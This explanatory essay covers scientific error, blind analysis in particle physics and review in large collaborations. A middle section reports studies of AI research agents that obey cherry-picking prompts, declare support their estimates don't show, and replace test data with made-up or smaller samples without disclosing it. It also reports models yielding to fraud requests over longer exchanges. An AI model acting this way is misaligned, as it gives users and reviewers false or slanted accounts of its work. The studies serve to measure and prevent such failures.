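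The results were also welcome, though not always because people expected them. Reinhart and Rogoff gave politicians a clear threshold, and the Duke signature contained genes that made biological sense. This fits Barlow's account of physicists who stop looking for errors when a result matches their expectations. The climate estimate and the near-perfect cancer classifiers don't fit. The estimate was about three times larger than similar earlier ones, and both results should have prompted a search for errors. Perhaps the authors searched and missed them, or perhaps they valued a striking result too much to doubt it, but we can't determine which from the published record.

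What the critics could prove depended on what they had:

| Case | What the critics had | Time from publication to public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Climate costs | Public data and methods | 16 months |
| Debt and growth | The authors' working spreadsheet, on request | 3 years |
| Protein structures | A separate structure that didn't fit | 5 years |
| Duke signatures | Raw data, partial lists and the model-fitting software, but no complete scripts | About 1 year |
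| Cancer microbiome | Public data and code | Just over 3 years |

Open data didn't guarantee a quick discovery, because someone also needed a reason to look, as Baggerly and Coombes did when their colleagues wanted to use the Duke group's method. But access to data and code determined how much critics could explain. Crystallographers could doubt Chang's structure for years without finding the cause, because it was in his program. Herndon needed only the spreadsheet, while Baggerly and Coombes had to work out which cell lines the Duke group had used by trying combinations until the software reproduced a published figure.

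### The errors that never became famous

These cases are a poor guide to how often internal checks fail. Suppose scientists make 1,000 serious errors, catch 950 before publication, and outsiders later expose five of the remaining 50. If the scientists had caught only 500, outsiders might still have exposed five, because few people have the time to reanalyse someone else's data. Five famous cases are therefore consistent with internal checks missing either 5% or 50% of serious errors. Errors that insiders catch usually leave no public trace. The OPERA collaboration found the faults behind its own faster-than-light neutrino result, but people remember this only because it had already announced the result.

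Selection also affects which kinds of errors become famous. Simple errors may be overrepresented because outsiders can prove that someone shifted a list by one row but can rarely prove that someone made a biased choice. Errors that make a result more exciting may be overrepresented too, because an error that hides a real effect often leaves nothing to publish, and nobody checks the work again. To estimate how common errors are, researchers have to choose papers without knowing whether they contain errors, as systematic reproduction studies do.

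## Do AI research agents bend analyses as people do?

Researchers can study error in AI agents by experiment, whereas they mostly have to infer human error from published papers. They give the same agent the same data many times, change only the wording of the request, and check whether the results change.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the coding tool used in Fujimura's run 018. According to Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents analysed four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect. The eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find an effect.

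Under ordinary prompts, the agents' estimates stayed stable. When openly asked for a significant result, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But they complied when a prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. They then tried one specification (a choice of variables, sample and statistical model) after another, and their estimates grew, most of all where the original study's design left the most choices open.

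An agent probably can't simply refuse this kind of request. Researchers should show how much a result depends on their choices, which requires trying many specifications. Whether the search becomes p-hacking depends on what someone later reports, and the agent may have finished by then.

Models that refuse to help with open misconduct can also give in during longer exchanges. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes an experiment that tested models with requests for help with research fraud. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once, but refused less reliably in longer exchanges. xAI's Grok-4 answered one request for invented benchmark results with a fictional paper.

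### Estimates and verdicts

Someone has to judge whether a set of estimates supports a hypothesis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested which changes under pressure, an AI agent's estimates or its verdict. They gave Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier study, 73 human teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and only eight concluded that immigration reduces support.

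Each agent did 20 separate runs with each of three prompts. The neutral prompt gave only the task. The belief prompt added that the agent was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and wanted tougher immigration laws. The cherry-picking prompt told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
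|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cherry-picking | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. In an average run, 18.7% of its estimates were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, with the neutral prompt, and 26.0% were with the cherry-picking prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues call the estimates essentially unchanged because the margins of error overlap. That is slightly too strong, since 20 runs can't rule out a moderate shift. But even with the cherry-picking prompt, about three quarters of the estimates gave the hypothesis no significant support, and the agent endorsed it nine times out of ten.

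Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the cherry-picking prompt, only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without such a rule supported the hypothesis.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. Like the agent in Fujimura's run 018, Claude Code could write a rule and later leave it out.

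In one run, the agent made up a rule afterwards and declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ignores whether the estimates differ from zero by more than chance would produce. The estimates also come from overlapping survey data, so they tend to point the same way.

The cherry-picking prompt openly asked for a biased selection, so the experiment measures obedience more than any bias of the agent's own. It also tested only one hypothesis. The prompt barely changed Codex's results, and an effect seen in only one of the two agents may well depend on the model version.

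The belief prompt is closer to ordinary human bias. Among the human teams, the third with the most anti-immigration views found an average effect of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for the middle third. The belief prompt moved each agent's average only from −0.008 to −0.007, slightly away from the hypothesis. This is weak evidence that agents resist a bias that affects people, because a sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for a conviction that someone has held for years. The human difference is also tiny, and only two of 24 teams in each of those groups supported the hypothesis.

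Balani and Panda tested only how a language model interprets results. They gave it finished summaries of results, so it could not change the analysis, and collected 480 reports. With a neutral request, the model almost always drew the right conclusion. When they told it to be brutally critical, it cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 reports.

They also told it to look hard for signs of significance in a study with too few observations to settle the question. All 30 reports were wrong. In most, it concluded too confidently that there was no effect, whereas the expected error was to claim one.

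These rates deserve some caution because another language model scored the reports. It could mark a report as reaching the wrong conclusion, or as reaching the right conclusion in a slanted tone. In each of these two groups, it gave 29 of the 30 reports both marks, although they contradict each other.

More encouragingly, when the summary showed that an apparent effect had failed a robustness check, the model reached the right conclusion in all 120 reports, whatever the prompt. The summary explicitly flagged the failure for every group of tasks, whereas the agent in run 018 had to compare its control runs with its main result and draw the conclusion itself. Automatically labeling each check as pass or fail might therefore help, though a summary in a prompt is much easier to keep track of than hundreds of files.

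### Faults that appear without pressure

Luo and colleagues looked for faults that arise when nobody is pushing for a result. They tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can both go from an idea to a finished paper. The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write its code. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others. Because the task was invented, the answer could not have been in the systems' training data.

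Both systems have a scoring step that compares finished experiments and picks one to develop or report. To find out what determines the choice, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five experiments each. Within each project, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. Luo and colleagues made a second version of each project with the test scores in reverse order. For each system, they recorded 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

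| System and experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Part of this shift is defensible. If an experiment does well in validation and terribly on the test data, a careful researcher would suspect that something is broken and might not report the experiment. That reasoning doesn't justify choosing the experiment that did worst in training and validation because its test score is high, as The AI Scientist v2 did about half the time.

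In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped the labels on 20% or 30% of the test data, so that even a perfect rule should score about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. In five runs it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, rather than looking at the answers. The finished papers did not always mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed this in neither paper. In its logs, it justified the change as a way to speed up training or prototyping.

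Some of the other choices were careless but not self-serving. Luo and colleagues offered the systems two equally good measures of accuracy and arranged the test labels so that one measure gave a worse score. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse score and a human p-hacker would have switched to the other.

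The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets when it could tell which ones were easy. Choosing from 20 datasets of varying difficulty, it picked one from the easiest group 18% of the time. This rose to 47% when the prompt also listed the best known score on each dataset, which indicates the dataset's difficulty.

Both systems date from 2025 and current agents run on much stronger models, so these rates are probably out of date. But the scoring step had access to the test scores because developers built the software that way, and using a better model doesn't remove that access.

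Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run the whole research loop by themselves. Only one has an external check inside the loop, and it is older than large language models. Seven others only rerun and rescore their own work, and the developers of the ninth claim to have validated its results but cite no external check. These counts are approximate, because two people who classified the systems agreed less often about autonomy than about whether developers had released the code.

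### When the design turns out to be flawed

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, gave up too early, whereas a human researcher with a disappointing result may be tempted to keep analysing until it improves. The agents proposed research directions close to those the human researchers had taken, then rejected them after trying them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets.

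The agents had instructions to get reviews of their drafts from a subagent and from outside reviewing tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a six-day project, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Each had $3,000 to spend on model use but stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of it left.

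Disclosing a flaw is more honest than hiding it, but it doesn't repair the study. The agents also presented negative results as substantive findings when they had too little data, much like the overconfident claim of no effect that Balani and Panda got from a model.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment for one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same problems, so the fault is less likely to lie in one model or its software. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The study's leaders also acknowledge, in AI as Normal Technology's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI systems improving themselves, and that this could have influenced their work.

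They also report that their co-authors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they committed to an early view too firmly to use feedback. If the problem is early commitment, a new agent that hasn't seen the early view might help, but it wouldn't help if agents can't think of a better design.

### Which human causes carry over?

Journals tend to reward positive results, and the scoring steps in the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested similarly favour high test scores. The evidence for this is direct, because the systems' choices changed when the researchers changed only those scores.

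It is less clear whether language models also pick up a preference for positive findings in training. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and Balani and Panda cite earlier research finding that these ratings can reward agreement over correctness. That research is about conversations, so it applies to data analysis only by analogy. A preference for positive findings also wouldn't explain why the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues overstated negative ones. Perhaps agents favour any definite conclusion, but this is a guess.

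There is better evidence that agents defer to the user. When the user asked for results that fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's verdicts supporting it rose from 10% to 90%. A junior researcher whose supervisor wants a certain answer is in a similar position. But someone can read the agent's instructions afterwards, while a supervisor's hints usually leave no record.

Agents may also know the accepted answer, as Barlow's physicists did. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published paper on immigration and social policy. With only a description of the methods, Codex matched an average of 1.1% of them exactly. When it could also see the published table, it averaged 39.4%, but it matched almost all of them in some runs and almost none in others. Claude Code averaged below 1% in both conditions.

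Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the successful runs happened to use the original software routine and its rounding. The assignment was to match the table, so aiming for it was acceptable. Coding agents are getting good at this sort of task, which *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tests on 54 papers. An agent that aimed for a known value while making a new measurement would repeat the physicists' mistake, but the reproduction experiment doesn't show that agents do this unasked.

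Agents could also look more resistant to bias than they are if they had access to the published answers. Asher and colleagues used published studies with null results, and the immigration question is well known to social scientists, so the models may have been trained on these results. In the immigration experiment, the agents could also search the web. When an agent finds no effect, that is weak evidence of resistance to bias if earlier results already pointed it to that answer. A fairer test would use unpublished data, or invented data like that of Luo and colleagues.

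Trouche and colleagues showed that people go easy on their own arguments. The agents reviewed their own papers harshly, but had trouble afterwards, when they had to act on the criticism. This may not hold for every agent. Ding and colleagues mention ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4, now an old model, could not reliably tell its correct outcomes from its flawed ones.

For some of the other human causes, the evidence is mostly analogy. None of these experiments tests whether a specific hypothesis keeps an agent from noticing absurd data, as it did with the students in the gorilla experiment. Agents built on similar models could share bad habits, much as graduate students pass them on. Alizadeh and colleagues found a possible case when Claude Code and Codex combined several survey questions into a single index, and both got results that differed from the human teams'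 in the same direction. That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the human teams were right.

Language models don't get tired, but agents do cut corners, as Agent Laboratory did with its smaller dataset. They can also drift from their instructions over a long project. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. This looks like what tired people do, but the cause must be different, so the usual remedies for tiredness may not help.

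The people who run an agent have careers to protect, although the agent itself does not. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating papers costs little, so a developer can submit many of them to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. Even an agent that reported every test it ran could not prevent this, because the developer makes the selection after the agent has finished.

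## How does blind analysis work, and what does it catch?

In a blind analysis, researchers settle every step of the analysis before they can see the result. They then reveal the result, which is called unblinding, and publish it whatever it is. Barlow's physicists stopped looking for bugs once their result matched the accepted value. If the result had been hidden, they couldn't have used that match to decide when to stop.

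Frank Dunnington used an early version of blind analysis in the 1930s to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. According to Roodman, Dunnington's answer depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to choose an arbitrary angle near 340 degrees. He measured the exact angle only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. Blinding became widespread in nuclear and particle physics in roughly the decade before Joshua Klein and Roodman reviewed it in 2005.

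### Hiding a number

Many precise measurements end in a single number, and a program can hide that number by adding a secret constant to it. Take the earlier example of the physicist with two bugs, where the true value is 10 and the accepted value is 8. Suppose the program adds 46 to every result before displaying it:

| Stage | Real result | Displayed result | Displayed result if the program also flips the sign |
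|---|---|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 11 | 57 | 35 |
| First bug fixed | 8 | 54 | 38 |
| Both bugs fixed | 10 | 56 | 36 |

Without blinding, the physicist stopped checking at 8 because it matched the accepted value. A blinded physicist sees 54 instead and can't tell that the result matches, so has no reason to stop there. If further checks reveal the second bug, the display changes to 56, and at unblinding the program subtracts 46 to give 10.

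The offset removes a bad reason to stop looking for bugs, but the physicist still needs a good set of checks to find the second one. Most of these checks work normally, because an offset leaves differences unchanged. If one half of the data gives 54 and the other half gives 58, the physicist can see the disagreement and investigate it. The range of possible offsets also has to be wide. If the physicist knew that the secret constant was between −1 and 1, they could tell from a displayed value of 11.5 that the result without the offset was well above 8.

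KTeV, an experiment that measured a very small quantity called ε′/ε in particle decays, used the version in the last column. Its program multiplied the result by a secret +1 or −1 before adding the constant. This hides the direction of each change, so a physicist who hopes for a low value can't tell which fixes lower the result. KTeV unblinded its result only a week before announcing it.

A plot can reveal the result before the analysis is finished. The BABAR experiment compared the decays of particles called B mesons with those of their antimatter counterparts, and plotting the two sets of decay times showed roughly how much they differed. To hide the difference, BABAR's software flipped one of the two curves and shifted both by a secret amount. The physicists later realised that they could plot the two sets added together, which also hid the difference.

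In other experiments, a constant offset hides nothing. Bernauer, Cline and colleagues (2023), in *Blinding for precision scattering experiments*, describe the problem for MUSE, which fires particles at protons to measure the proton's radius. The radius depends on how the number of scattered particles changes with the angle. If the software multiplied all the counts by one secret factor, the physicists could work out the factor, because they know what the counts should be in the limit where the proton receives no momentum. So MUSE's software hides some of the particle tracks, with a probability that depends on the angle θ:

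p = (0.2/3) × (A + 0.3 cos Bθ) × (3 − θ)

A and B are secret constants that differ by particle type, charge and beam momentum. If A is 0.8, the software hides 22% of the tracks at an angle of zero and a different share at other angles. It encrypts these tracks instead of deleting them, and any two of the three key holders can restore them.

### Hiding events

Searches for very rare events need a different method, because a handful of events can decide the result. One experiment looked for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, which the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, did not predict. The physicists knew where such a decay would appear on a plot of two measured quantities. They drew a box around that region and didn't look inside until they had fixed their selection rules and estimated how many background events (ordinary events that look like the signal) it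 would contain.

Suppose a team expects an average of 0.5 background events in the box and finds three events. The probability of at least three by chance is 1.4%, which looks interesting. If a slightly stricter rule removes one, the probability of at least two is 9%, which is unremarkable. Either rule might be reasonable, and a team that can see the events can hardly avoid knowing which result each rule gives. Physicists usually make the hidden box a little larger than the region they expect to use, so that they can also choose the region's final edges blind.

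This method fails when nobody knows where the signal would be, as in a search for a new particle of unknown mass. Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias, and particle physics has a history of apparent signals that turned out to be artifacts. If a team can estimate the background separately, it can still finalize its selection rules before searching.

Other measurements require a close look at the signal itself. To measure how often a particle decays in a certain way, physicists have to study the decays they have selected and compare them with simulations. They can develop the analysis on a small share of the data, then run it unchanged on all of it. If the share is too small, they may miss a background, and if it is too large, most of the final sample has already influenced their choices. Leaving that share out of the final result would solve the second problem but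 make the result somewhat less precise.

Alternatively, someone can secretly mix simulated events into the data and remove them at the end. If the analysts count 130 events, they don't know that 37 are fake and the real count is 93, so they can't tell whether 130 is high or low. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, has also used a secret fake signal to test whether its scientists would detect it and handle it properly.

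### The secret clock at Fermilab

Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment combined several layers of blinding. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. A number called g describes the magnet's strength. It is slightly larger than 2, and physicists report the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a value of a that eventually stood about 3.5 standard deviations from the theoretical prediction, so the Fermilab physicists knew which results would support a possible discovery.

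The Muon g-2 collaboration stored muons in a magnetic ring and measured how quickly the muons' spins turned relative to their direction of travel, which was about 229,077.5 times a second. This measurement depended on the clock that timed the detectors, so the collaboration hid the result from itself by keeping the clock's exact frequency secret. The clock normally ran at 40 MHz, but for the experiment it ran at a frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, according to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026). Greg Bock, Joe Lykken and Rick Ford, who worked at Fermilab but were not part of the collaboration, set and monitored the clock.

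Suppose they had set it to 39.998 MHz. Each tick would last slightly longer than the analysts assumed, so the analysts would calculate a frequency that was slightly too high:

229,077.5 × 40 / 39.998 ≈ 229,089.0

This is wrong by 11.5 cycles a second, while the statistical uncertainty of the last and largest dataset was only about 0.03. Knowing the range of possible settings would still have left the true frequency uncertain by more than 11 cycles a second.

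Five teams analysed the spin data, and each had its own secret software offset on top of the hidden clock. This kept them from comparing answers early and adjusting their work until the answers matched. Once every team's finished work had passed an independent review, they all switched to the same offset, which was still secret. They could then check whether their answers agreed without knowing the true answer.

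*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that this comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses in the final average. Fixing the problems changed the results by a few parts per billion. Two other teams, also working blind, analysed the magnetic field with separate code. The collaboration learned the true clock setting only when every part of the measurement was complete and frozen.

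The final value was a = 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. It agrees with the theoretical prediction published in 2025, which differs considerably from the one published in 2020. Nearly all the change in the prediction comes from new calculations of one contribution, and theorists are still trying to resolve conflicts in the data behind the older method. If the Fermilab physicists had fixed bugs until they matched the 2020 prediction, they would have moved away from the value theorists now predict. But nobody ran an unblinded analysis for comparison, so we can't tell whether blinding changed the result.

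### Faults found after unblinding

Blinding didn't catch every error at Fermilab. While working on the last dataset, the physicists discovered that part of a correction in their earlier published results had the wrong sign. They also revised two other corrections, for small drifts in the detectors' sensitivity and for stray magnetic fields. Together, these changes moved the two earlier results by 50 and 98 parts per billion. The larger shift is about half that result's uncertainty. The physicists settled all three corrections before they unblinded the new data, so they could not choose them to make the old and new results agree.

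A fault is harder to handle when someone finds it after the team has unblinded the result. Klein and Roodman hold that a team shouldn't publish an analysis it knows to be wrong just because it did the work blind. Bernauer and colleagues suggest changing only what the fault requires and freezing everything else. The team should also publish the uncorrected result, so that readers can see how much changed after the team knew the answer.

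A group at Irvine did something similar when it measured the force of gravity. It knew one of its test masses only to within 1%, while someone outside the group knew the exact value. After unblinding, the group published its original result and later an improved analysis.

This rule is hard to follow because somebody has to decide which changes the fault requires, and by then everyone knows which changes would be welcome. The rule also doesn't stop people from searching harder for faults after an unwelcome result than after a welcome one, so a team could follow it perfectly and still produce a biased record.

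Unblinding in stages reduces this problem. MUSE plans to start with its data on pions, which are not the focus of any dispute. The physicists can then find and correct faults in the shared parts of the analysis before they see the contested results.

### Is blinding worth the trouble?

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments: Is this trip necessary?*, thinks that blind analysis usually isn't necessary. He bases his case mostly on Klein and Roodman's review. They examined the history of four measurements and found that new results fitted the earlier averages about twice as well as they fitted the values accepted today, but they acknowledged that they could not say conclusively whether bias was the cause. Golub points out that the large jumps in the measured values coincide with large improvements in precision, which suggests that physicists had switched to better techniques.

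He also argues that blinding has drawbacks. Physicists find many faults only while working with the data, so hiding part of it can delay their discovery. KTeV's physicists, for example, had to reveal their secret sign early to assess their errors properly. A hidden region can also contain something nobody expected. Golub quotes the physicist Burton Richter, whose team was searching for a rare decay and concentrated on reducing the background, because an earlier experiment had set a very low limit on the decay's rate. Then Richter heard that physicists at CERN had found it at a rate about a hundred times higher than that limit. He changed a setting and immediately saw the signal, which the team could have seen on the first day.

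Bernauer and colleagues had made the case for blinding a month earlier. They call it a "well-established fact" that an analyst's biases can affect results, which is too strong given what Klein and Roodman conceded about physics. Their better argument, which is close to Barlow's, is that a team can never prove it has thought of every source of error, and is more likely to stop looking when the result is what it expected. The psychological experiments on biased judgment make this plausible, though most did not involve professional scientists.

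How much blinding hinders an analysis depends on what it hides. An offset hides one number and leaves nearly everything else visible, and the Muon g-2 teams found and fixed faults while blind. BABAR's physicists had reservations at first, but blinding became their standard method. Golub's objection is stronger for hidden boxes than for offsets, because researchers can't notice a strange event in a region they aren't allowed to examine.

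Richter's story supports Golub less than it seems to. In the passage Golub quotes, nobody had hidden the signal from Richter's team. They overlooked it because they trusted an earlier result, which is the kind of mistake blinding is supposed to prevent. Still, the story shows how long an obvious signal can go unnoticed when nobody looks in the right place.

A hidden offset seems worth using whenever it takes little effort, even though nobody has measured how much bias it removes. A hidden box needs more justification, and the team should decide beforehand how to handle surprises.

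Golub also argues that blinding doesn't stop people who are determined to get a certain answer. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) supports this for observational studies, where researchers compare groups they did not assign at random. It uses theory and simulations to show that blinded analysts can introduce about as much bias as unblinded ones, apparently if they are malicious or self-interested. People who know a subject well can often guess which way a choice will move the result. Bernauer and colleagues accept this limit and designed MUSE's system to prevent unconscious bias and accidental leaks, not deliberate sabotage.

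### The W boson and the limits of blinding

Honest analysts can also get the wrong answer from a blind analysis. In 2022 the CDF collaboration at Fermilab published the most precise measurement yet of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. Its physicists had hidden the result from themselves during the analysis by adding a secret offset to it. They found a mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, far above the Standard Model's prediction of about 80,357 MeV. In 2024 the CMS collaboration at CERN measured 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which agrees with the prediction.

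The two measurements differ by 73.3 MeV. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of this difference is √(9.4² + 9.9²) ≈ 13.7 MeV, so they disagree by more than five standard deviations. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, so at least one measurement probably has an error much larger than its stated uncertainty.

Blinding makes it less likely that CDF's physicists steered their analysis towards a sensational result. It doesn't show that they calibrated their detector correctly or used a good enough model of how W bosons form and decay. If a calibration error adds 70 MeV to the real result, it also adds 70 MeV to the displayed result, and subtracting the offset doesn't remove it. CMS's agreement with the Standard Model doesn't show which measurement is right, since agreement with an expected value is weak evidence that an analysis is correct. To find the cause of the disagreement,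 people have to compare the calibrations and models directly.

Particle physicists combine blinding with other checks. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) mentions blinding alongside strict review and repeated internal tests.

### Blinding outside physics

Blind analysis is much less common in other fields. *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (2020) found only two groups of researchers who had used blinding in software engineering studies. Psychologists have recently become more interested in blind analysis, partly because it lets them respond to problems in their data without knowing how each response affects the result. *Flexible yet fair* (Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2019) proposed it as a more flexible alternative to preregistration.

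*Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) describes how blind analysis works in the social sciences. A data manager alters the data to remove the effect of interest. A separate analyst develops the whole analysis on the altered data, registers it, and only then receives the real data.

Suppose a study tests whether a message makes people donate more. The data manager shuffles the donations among the participants. The analyst can still see how many people failed the comprehension questions and whether any donation is impossibly large, but can't see whether people who read the message gave more. If each participant made donations both with and without the message, the data manager shuffles each person's donations separately.

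Shuffled data can also serve as a null control, like the one that could have exposed the error in the cancer microbiome classifiers. But shuffling can hide mistakes too. If someone had shuffled the contradictory labels in the Duke data, an analyst would have assumed that the shuffling caused the contradictions.

Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen recommend blinding for replication studies, where researchers repeat someone else's experiment. In a replication project they took part in, the original authors raised concerns about data quality and coding errors after seeing the results. Some of the concerns were reasonable, but by then nobody could judge them without knowing which side they would help. If the original authors received shuffled data first, they could raise the same concerns more credibly. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen have not yet tested whether this prevents disputes.

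The best evidence on blinding outside physics comes from an experiment by Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023), *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*. They asked 120 teams to use data from the same survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries to test whether religious people report higher well-being, and whether this depends on how normal it is to be religious in their country. Before receiving the real data, 61 teams preregistered their analysis and 59 developed it on blinded data.

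The teams that used blinding were less likely to deviate from their plans than those that preregistered, with estimated probabilities of 20% and 38%, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, a summary by the researchers. The difference was clearest in decisions that depend on what the data look like. Ten of the 11 teams that changed their rules for excluding participants had preregistered, as had eight of the nine that changed how they measured religiosity.

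Sarafoglou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 71.4 for this effect, so the results were about 71 times as likely if blinding reduces deviations as under the competing hypothesis. They had also expected blinding to save time, but found strong evidence that both methods took about the same amount. They found no evidence that blinding felt like less effort.

These results show that people make more realistic plans when they can inspect altered data, but not that blinding leads to more accurate conclusions. The teams reported their own deviations, and a team can follow a bad plan without deviating from it. Bias also had little room to change the answer to the first question, because all but three of the 120 teams found that religious people reported higher well-being.

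## How do large physics collaborations check a result before releasing it?

In a large physics collaboration, the analysts don't decide alone when a blind analysis is finished. CMS and ATLAS, two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, have more than 3,000 physicists each. Every CMS paper carries the names of all the CMS physicists, so a mistake by a handful of people damages everyone's reputation. Before a paper goes to a journal, colleagues who did not do the analysis have several chances to stop it.

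### One analysis at CMS

CMS described the usual route in 2011. Conveners, the physicists who coordinate a working group on a topic such as the Higgs boson, control the early stages:

| Stage | Who reads or hears what | Who can hold up the work |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The conveners hear a presentation | The conveners |
| Pre-approval | All members can see the analysis for at least a week, then question an author at a meeting | The conveners, who call the meeting only when they are satisfied |
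| Committee review | Typically three reviewers examine the analysis | The review committee |
| Approval talk | All members can read the frozen documentation for two weeks, then ask questions | The review committee, which can ask for more work |
| Collaboration-wide review | Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on the draft | Any signatory whose comment leads to changes |
| Final reading | The committee, the authors and others go through the whole paper | The Publication Committee |

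Reviewers depend on the analysis note, an internal document that explains the work in detail. SPRACE, a Brazilian group in CMS, calls these notes "an essential basis for all the steps in the publication process". According to Science 2.0's *The Plot of the Week*, documenting every step and defending it at meetings can take longer than any other phase.

Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* follows a team looking for proton collisions that produce three heavy particles at once, each a W or Z boson. The Standard Model predicts such collisions, but nobody had observed them. Hannsjörg Weber, a postdoc at Fermilab, and his colleagues got approval to search for three W bosons, then found that their method wasn't sensitive enough. They published that search in March 2019 and spent another nine months on a version that included Z bosons.

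Next they needed permission to unblind. CMS explains that at least two independent teams usually carry out the steps of an analysis and compare their results in a region of the data where they expect no signal. No one looks at the region where the signal should be until the results are similar and the wider collaboration has signed off. In Weber's case, the conveners and the review committee gave permission after several rounds of questions, and the team saw the signal a few hours later.

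Reviewers question the method before anyone knows which result their objections would favour. According to Junk and Lyons, if reviewers discover that a team tuned its selection rules to make the result larger, the team must discard the data it used for tuning and collect more.

The later stages caught a different kind of problem. During the collaboration-wide review, Weber's team learned from non-expert colleagues' comments that readers could misinterpret its results in a way it had not considered, and it reworked the paper to prevent this. The final part of the review took four months.

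*A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a slightly different division of work at ATLAS. An editorial board joins before the team writes its first draft, and can decide that the analysis isn't worth publishing in its proposed form. The whole collaboration then sees two successive drafts. Finally, the chair of the Publication Committee and the spokesperson, who heads the collaboration, must both approve the paper. People judge the physics, while software checks the formatting and compares some 3,000 author names with the journal's proofs.

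Individual members have the weaker power to take their names off the paper. Junk and Lyons describe this for CDF, the Fermilab collaboration that measured the W boson's mass. It happens rarely. They think readers should take notice if a significant fraction of a collaboration refuses to sign, but one missing name among thousands is much easier to overlook.

### What each layer can see

Adding reviewers helps most when they can notice different problems. Members of the working group know the methods, while members of the review committee have worked on similar analyses but not on this one. Some collaborations also have a statistics committee, which can advise a team before it commits to a flawed method. Journal referees often belong to rival collaborations, and according to Junk and Lyons they sometimes find problems that thousands of authors missed.

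Parallel analyses can catch a programming mistake that no reader would notice, but the teams are usually not fully independent. Junk and Lyons explain that calibrating a detector and reconstructing the particles' tracks takes so much effort that collaborations usually do it once and share the results. Dedicated groups handle the calibration, which reduces bias because each group has to serve everyone and can't easily favour one team's hoped-for result. However, an undetected error in the shared calibration can affect every analysis that uses it.

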